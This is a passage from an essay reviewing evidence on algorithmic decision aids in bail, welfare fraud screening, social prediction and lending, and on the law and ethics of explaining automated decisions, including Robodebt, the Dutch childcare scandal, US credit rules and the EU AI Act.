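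Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found a possible reason for the poor results. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session without practice and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 published studies included feedback on outcomes. The table compares people and AI together with whichever was better alone, in conditions where the AI explained its output:

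| | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanation and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany reliable predictions. This is plausible, but it rests on 24 results. None of the studies with feedback randomly varied whether people received it, so they may have differed from the other studies in other ways.

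Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. If they are right, explanations should be more useful in a radiology department that receives biopsy results within days than in a court or a bank. A lender waits months or years to see whether a borrower defaults, and neither lenders nor judges find out which refusals and detentions were mistakes.

### What would settle the question

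A trial could randomly assign working doctors or loan officers to one of four conditions: a black box's predictions alone, the same predictions with real explanations, the same predictions with scrambled explanations, or an equally accurate readable model. Half of each group would learn the right answer after every case. If scrambled explanations helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than their content, such as making people slow down. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this control, in which clinicians chose insulin doses for 10 cases without knowing that the researchers had shuffled the explanations.

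The trial should report how often people followed correct advice separately from how often they overruled wrong advice. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overruling rate from 40% to 50%. If the model is wrong in a tenth of cases, that means about 3,900 decisions per group and 31,000 across all eight groups, or more if some participants are consistently more sceptical than others. Researchers could run a smaller trial by including more errors, but people who saw an error every few minutes would probably become more suspicious than they are at work.

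Inspection before deployment should be tested separately. Researchers could plant faults in models, such as a rule that asthma lowers risk, and give each model to a team of analysts and doctors for a week. Some teams would get a readable model and others a black box with every explanation method they wanted. The researchers would then count the faults each team found and the sound rules it wrongly rejected, which would test Rudin's claim where it is most plausible. An earlier study cited by Hatherley and colleagues suggests that post hoc methods may miss misleading cues unless someone already suspects them. If the teams with readable models found many more faults, hospitals would have good reason to prefer such models even if busy doctors never looked at the rules again.

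## Whether predictions improve on unaided human decisions

A model whose mistakes nobody catches can still be an improvement if people make more mistakes without it. A model improves decisions only if the outcome is predictable, the model predicts it better than officials do, officials act on the predictions, and acting on them leads to better decisions. Researchers have tested all four conditions, mostly in American courts. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools in criminal justice.

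### How well anyone can predict a life

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Wang and colleagues cite against predictive optimization. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published its results in 2020. They gave competing teams survey data on more than 4,200 American families, covering each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the teams submitted 160 models, all of which predicted poorly.

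Salganik and colleagues scored the models by R², which compares a model with the crude method of predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winners.

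Predictions were also poor across a much wider set of outcomes than those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with over 15,000 features and up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model that their procedure selected did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a regression on one automatically chosen feature, the selected model added 0.01 to R² at the median.

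Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other. For height, a regression on two features, sex and height percentile at age nine, matched the best model's R² of 0.62. Machine learning had appeared to succeed on height because it was first compared with a regression on sex alone, which reached only 0.33.

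These figures are provisional because Cantrell and colleagues have used only half of the families so far and are holding back the rest for a final check. They did not test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which might do better. Larger datasets might also help, although the kind of information collected can matter more than the number of people covered. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes a competition to predict who would have a child. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register, largely because the survey asked people about their intentions.

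Researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why prediction had failed. Their 2023 paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, distinguishes irreducible error, or noise, from learning error, which comes from patterns that an algorithm missed. More data or a better method could reduce only learning error.

This is strong evidence against ranking children by how their lives will turn out. It is weaker evidence about bail, where a forecast covers months instead of six years and the file may show whether the defendant has missed court before. Weak predictions can be useful for deciding whom to offer help, because an unnecessary offer does little harm.

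### People against COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared lay people with COMPAS in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their average accuracy was 62%. Twenty participants assessed each defendant, and the majority answer was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

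A formula with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, also scored about 67%. The tie between people and COMPAS therefore probably reflects how little these records help predict future arrests, and it isn't evidence that people are good at this task.

In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was larger when participants weren't told the right answers.

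Feedback matters because it teaches people how common the outcome is. Nearly half of the Broward County defendants reoffended, so participants who expected half to reoffend would start out about right. Violent reoffending is much rarer, so participants with the same expectation would predict it far too often until feedback corrected them. Without feedback, people predicted violent reoffending correctly about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the algorithm. This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because if one defendant in ten commits a violent crime, predicting "no" for everyone is also right 90% of the time.

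Lin and colleagues' other change, adding more risk factors to the descriptions, provides better evidence that algorithms can distinguish defendants by risk. Dressel and Farid had shown people only a few facts, most of them relevant. When the descriptions included more risk factors, the algorithms made better use of them than the participants did. A fitted formula applies the same weights in every case, while a person has to decide how much a lost job matters relative to two old convictions and may decide differently in the next case.

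Conditions in court are closer to those in Lin's experiment than to those in Dressel and Farid's, because judges read longer files and learn slowly, if at all, what happened to the people they released. But neither experiment tested judges, who have experience and can see and question the defendant.

### What would happen if judges followed an algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges' pretrial release decisions using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained boosted trees to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants rated riskiest by the algorithm, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

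An algorithm that jailed different people would release some whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in leniency among judges who were assigned similar cases.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 miss court. The researchers start with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and count the ten the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. Because those ten were actually released, the records show whether they missed court, and the researchers don't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. If six of the ten missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did too. The algorithm then matches the strict judges' release rate with two fewer missed court dates.

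This method can only evaluate decisions to jail more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of replacing all the judges' decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges may have jailed people for good reasons that the file did not record, which would make these estimates too high. The researchers still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions about jailed defendants.

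They also trained a model to imitate the judges. It made better decisions than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual standards consistently from day to day. This suggests that a court could get some of the benefit by making judges more consistent, for example with written guidelines, without predicting anything about defendants.

The study is the best evidence that prediction could improve bail decisions, but its gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides. The study also leaves out most of the moral reasons a judge may have for releasing a risky defendant.

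### What judges did with risk scores

Kentucky made a risk score mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined the effects using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The score had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson allowed for regional trends.

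A court that releases more people should expect more missed court dates, so the rise in missed dates doesn't prove that judges made worse decisions. But Kentucky had no gains comparable to those in the New York simulation.

Judges often override algorithms' scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether these overrides improve decisions. Like Kleinberg's team, they used differences between judges with similar cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

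A ban on overrides would therefore improve the average decision in that court, but it would also block the useful overrides its best judges make. The court could instead track each judge's overrides and give judges with good records more freedom to override. To tell skill from luck, it would need many cases per judge and a method for estimating the missing outcomes.

Neither study randomized who saw a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge at a defendant's first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment, a readable points score, and a recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. The first analysis, of 1,891 cases, found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.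 There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a modest benefit. If 15% of defendants miss court, the difference would have to be about five percentage points or more for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Where the judge and the score disagreed, the score's recommendation tended to be harsher, and replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions less accurate. The comparison with the score alone is less direct, because the score was never used by itself to decide a case.

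This seems to contradict the results from New York and from Angelova's team, but the studies differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a complex model on local records, while the Public Safety Assessment applies the same points in every county that uses it. The Dane County analysis also counts unnecessary cash bail as an error, which penalizes harsh recommendations. And a trial in one county can't show how judges elsewhere would compare. On this evidence, a well-fitted local model can probably predict better than most judges, but giving judges a general-purpose score has not produced a clear benefit. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research across several disciplines, also concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

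### The Smart Check pilot in Amsterdam

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and tried to avoid the usual faults of such systems. Caseworkers already chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

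The model was an explainable boosting machine, as Lighthouse Reports confirms in its account of its methods. This is the additive model that did well in the credit comparisons. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city released versions of the model and ran tests for the journalists on data it could not share. It also consulted welfare recipients, whose Participation Council got some inputs removed but still wanted the project stopped. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

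The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction of the bias depended on the measure:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
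| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training cases according to the applicant's nationality, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

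In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Staff could not confidently rule out discrimination. Some wanted another year to improve the model, but in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still includes the claim that it selects applications better than staff do.

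Part of the failure came from the training data. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. If 7% was also the true rate among new applicants, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56, the threshold for a flag, would mean about a 9% chance that the application deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags.

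The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The city also had no caseworkers screening the same applications without the model, so it had to compare the pilot with earlier results.

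Because Smart Check was interpretable, outsiders could see what the model used and test it on invented applicants. Interpretability did not correct the labels, which came from caseworkers' past suspicions, and the city admitted those labels were open to interpretation. Although the city was unusually open and careful, the model was still the wrong choice for the decision as the city had set it up.

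The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the project and went back to caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. One council member recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to contact residents personally.

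### When more places are worth more than better predictions

That suggestion raises a general question about how an institution should spend its next euro. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies it with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from serving slightly more people / gain from predicting slightly better

In his simplest model, people's benefits from a programme follow a bell curve. The ratio equals γ/α, where γ is the correlation between predicted and true benefit and α is the share of people the programme can serve. If a model explains 4% of the variation in benefit, γ is 0.2, and with places for 5% of people the ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4. Adding places is the better investment unless a small increase in capacity costs more than four times as much as an equal improvement in prediction.

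Many programmes try to reach the people in greatest need instead of those who would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a formula for the share of these people a programme will find. Suppose an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and can interview 20% of all jobseekers. By this formula, a model with an R² of 0.25 would let it find about 44% of that group. Raising R² to 0.35 would increase this to 49%, while interviewing 30% of jobseekers with the original model would increase it to 58%.

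Improving prediction is the better option in two situations: when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, so the first improvements make a large difference, and when the model is already nearly perfect and the office has just enough capacity. Most public programmes fall between these extremes.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained boosted trees on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested them on cases from 2015. R² was only 0.15, but by interviewing the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, an office would reach 56% of those who stayed unemployed for more than a year, compared with 25% if it chose at random. Reaching 75% of these long-term unemployed would require interviewing about 40% of all jobseekers. So a model can predict individuals poorly and still direct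 help much better than chance.

They also tried a small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It found 1–8% fewer high-risk jobseekers, a loss the office could make up by interviewing some more people. A manager can therefore compare the cost of a black box with the cost of the extra interviews that would let the readable model find as many people.

Perdomo states that these results apply only to goods such as tutoring or cash, where serving one more person usually helps. They don't support adding jail cells or fraud investigations, because the additional people affected may be worse off. For bail, the comparable investment would be something like court reminders or transport. In Amsterdam, it might have been an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, which the digital rights campaigner Hans de Zwart proposed as an alternative.

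Even when a programme distributes goods, expanding its capacity is not always better than improving its predictions. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, argue that the better choice depends on each programme's data, costs and current size, and offer software to calculate it. They cite research on Wisconsin schools in which warning systems could provide much of their benefit without predictions about individual pupils. But they also cite a study in which outreach to tenants at risk of eviction worked much better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

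Liu and colleagues report the two best-known education results, which are also mixed. Wisconsin's dropout warnings seem to have had little or no effect on pupils. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

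### What would settle the question

The missing evidence is a trial that compares a score with real alternatives, including ones that use no predictions. A state could randomly assign bail cases to four groups:

- The judge decides alone.
- The judge decides with a locally validated score.
- The court releases everyone with a low score unless the judge gives written reasons to detain.
- The court releases everyone charged with certain minor offences, under a published rule written without predictions, unless the judge gives written reasons.

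Half of the released defendants in every group would get court reminders. The researchers would count days in jail, missed court dates, new arrests for violence and lost jobs. They would need about 4,700 released defendants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed court dates from 15% to 13%. Judges in some courtrooms should never see a score, because judges who see scores in some cases might apply what they learn to cases they are supposed to decide alone. The trial should run for several years, because the early changes in Kentucky faded.

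If the published rule did as well as the score, courts would have little reason to make predictions about individual defendants. If release by score did clearly better than both the rule and the judges, opponents of prediction would have to defend the extra jail time or missed court dates on moral grounds. And if the score helped only when it set the default, it would be hard to justify the current practice of giving it to judges as advice.

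A welfare office could test a model against its caseworkers at relatively low cost by sending a small random sample of applications to experienced investigators who don't know whether the model or a caseworker flagged them. The findings would have no consequences for the applicants. They would show how many errors the model and the caseworkers each miss and how many false alarms each raises, and would provide training labels that don't depend on whom the office suspected in the past. If about 3% of applications contain serious problems, a sample of 3,000 would include around 90 of them, enough for a rough overall comparison but not for a separate one within each nationality.

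## What people are owed and what the law requires

A trial can show which way of deciding makes fewer mistakes, but not what an institution owes the people affected by them. A woman who is refused a loan may want to know why, even if the lender's model is the most accurate one available, so that she can correct an error in her file or improve her chances next year. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a right to an explanation, and the legal requirements differ for loans, medicine and criminal justice.

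### The argument for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying teachers who performed badly, to improve its schools, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

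Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and she sets three tests for it. The limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's own case to an institution and to pursue one's goals within it. People need to have a say in the rules, plan so that they meet them, and get mistakes corrected. Her argument covers hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods. Punishment is the clearest case. A state may punish people only if they had a chance to obey the law, and nobody can deliberately obey a rule they can't find out about.

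She asks for two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it. A causal explanation tells people what generally produces the result the rule rewards. A lender might explain that it compares debt with income because heavily indebted borrowers are less able to keep up payments in a bad month, and add that people who pay down their credit cards first tend to repay new loans.

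One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. The applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment agency. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a score alone would not tell them what the employer thought it measured, so they could not judge whether it was a good reason to turn them down.

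Cost is a harder problem. Most people can't use a full technical account, and giving everyone a personal explanation would be too expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, provided by the institution or by experts who charge nothing. A black box could still make the decisions if simpler rules explained them.

This concession weakens her argument. For some applicants, the simple rules will give the opposite of the decision they received, so the lender would owe them a different explanation. These applicants may include the people with the best grounds for complaint.

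In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation helps people only if it is true and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that such explanations make decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go. Choosing a research director probably requires that kind of discovery, but checking whether someone's income is below a fixed limit does not. They would still require a full explanation where legality, fairness or trust calls for one.

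Their objection depends on how much accuracy we give up to get an explanation, and for loans the loss looks small. On the card-default data, the additive model's AUC was 0.002 below that of the best black box, and a lender can read the reasons for its predictions directly off the curves. The objection is stronger for scans, or for a doctor's judgement at the bedside.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* goes further and argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, so it recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcome checks can show that a lender refuses too many good borrowers from one neighbourhood, which no single applicant could discover. But an applicant can't learn from them that her file contains someone else's debt.

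### Whether algorithms face a stricter standard than people

Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reached their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge can give reasons for denying bail, but those reasons don't reveal the mental process behind the decision, which the judge may not know either.

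Some psychological evidence supports the suspicion. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the different demands to our mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Both premises can be challenged. The first seems right when comparing deep networks with the inner workings of the brain, but it leaves out what happens after a decision. A lawyer can cross-examine an official, who has to answer questions nobody anticipated.

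The second premise is weaker still. Other philosophers reply that institutions bear more responsibility for their algorithms than for the minds of their staff, because they can design the algorithms as they like. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Its control software relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. Engineers could learn what to fix by examining the software's design, but not from an explanation that the software "believed" the nose was too high. Nobody can inspect or rewire a judge in this way, and a judge, unlike a scoring formula, has a claim to privacy of thought.

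The opacity of human minds is a poor reason to forgo greater openness if that openness requires little sacrifice. The scale on which institutions use a shared score is another reason for openness. But the comparison with human minds is an objection to replacing an unexplained score with an equally unexplained human decision. Vredenburgh avoids this dispute because she would require explanations from opaque bureaucracies too.

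### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who reviewed the flagged claims received no information about why the model gave those claims high risk scores. Parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong.

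The authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had missed a small part of her own contribution, or could not document it, might have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

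An explanation would have helped parents who had only left out a document. It would have helped much less if a parent had actually made a small mistake, because until 2019 the courts would have upheld the repayment demand. Recourse requires someone with the power to change the decision and legal grounds for doing so. Replacing the model with an interpretable one would have exposed the use of nationality, but the repayment rule would still have ruined families.

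Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using a formula that was easy to understand. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If someone had not supplied payslips, it divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and treated any reported income below that average as evidence of overpayment.

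Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The formula would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the formula would produce an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. She would receive a demand for A$5,525 although she had reported everything correctly.

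Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove that she owed anything. Robodebt left her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt calculated from average earnings was not valid. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

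Vredenburgh uses the scheme to argue that people can often hold an institution to account if they know its general method, even without knowing how it handled each case. The history supports her only in part. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its practice, and other recipients could not rely on his reasoning because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. People could identify the error because the rule was readable, but correcting it for everyone took a court case that the government could not ignore.

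### Laws that require reasons

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender withdraws existing credit and, in most cases, when it makes the terms worse.

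Regulation B, administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), contains the detailed rules. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. American credit law applies much the same standard to people and algorithms.

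The commentary accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a points score. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scored 85:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
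| Debt compared with income | 15 | 27 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 19 | none | 22 | 2 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 17 | none | 23 | 3 |

The first method lists debt first, and the second lists payment history first. Both are lawful, but an applicant who can work on only one problem might choose a different one depending on which letter she receives. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. That is much less than Vredenburgh asks for, since the applicant doesn't learn why the factor matters or how much she would have to change.

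An additive model supplies the numbers for such a table directly. A black box has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate them with a post hoc explanation, which may misstate how the model reached its result. In 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* stated that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote added that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, which might be impossible for some models. In September 2023, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* told lenders not to pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if those reasons didn't fit the case.

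The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). For now, the agency has decided that it should not enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

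With the 2022 circular withdrawn, the statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary the circular relied on still requires accurate ones. Applicants can also sue lenders directly. For these reasons, a lender would be unwise to give vague reasons. But the withdrawal removed the agency's clear statement about black boxes and post hoc explanations, so a court would now have to decide from the older texts how much evidence a lender needs that its explanations are right.

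The CFPB has since changed another part of Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. American credit regulation now gives less support to judging models by their outcomes. This makes notices of reasons more important, but they do little to reveal unequal effects because each applicant sees only her own notice.

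European law comes closer to requiring companies to tell people what would have changed a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an intelligible account of the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that the company might tell her to what extent changes in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

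The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which is more useful to an applicant than an American notice that lists only "amount of debt" and "payment history". Lenders can produce counterfactual explanations for black boxes too, so the European rules on reasons push them toward interpretable models less than they might seem to. An interpretable model does, however, make the explanation easier for outsiders to verify.

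Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. If an organization makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems used for credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage, but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as part of medical products.

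The right has little practical use yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had entered into force and moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for other systems. A loan applicant will probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

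### Laws that require or encourage testing

American bank regulators have long preferred testing to any particular form of model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2, to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts:

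- **Conceptual soundness.** The bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Where theory is of little help, it can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model should test it even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation if it limits or closely monitors that use.

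This is fairly close to what London wants, but there are two large differences. First, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Second, it defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, and its examples concern the bank's losses, reports and decisions, even though a model that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers might cost the bank little.

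It doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, so banks have to choose their own controls for them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so an American bank that adopted an averaging formula like Robodebt's would probably not have to treat it as a model. The duty to give applicants reasons applies however simple or complex the system is.

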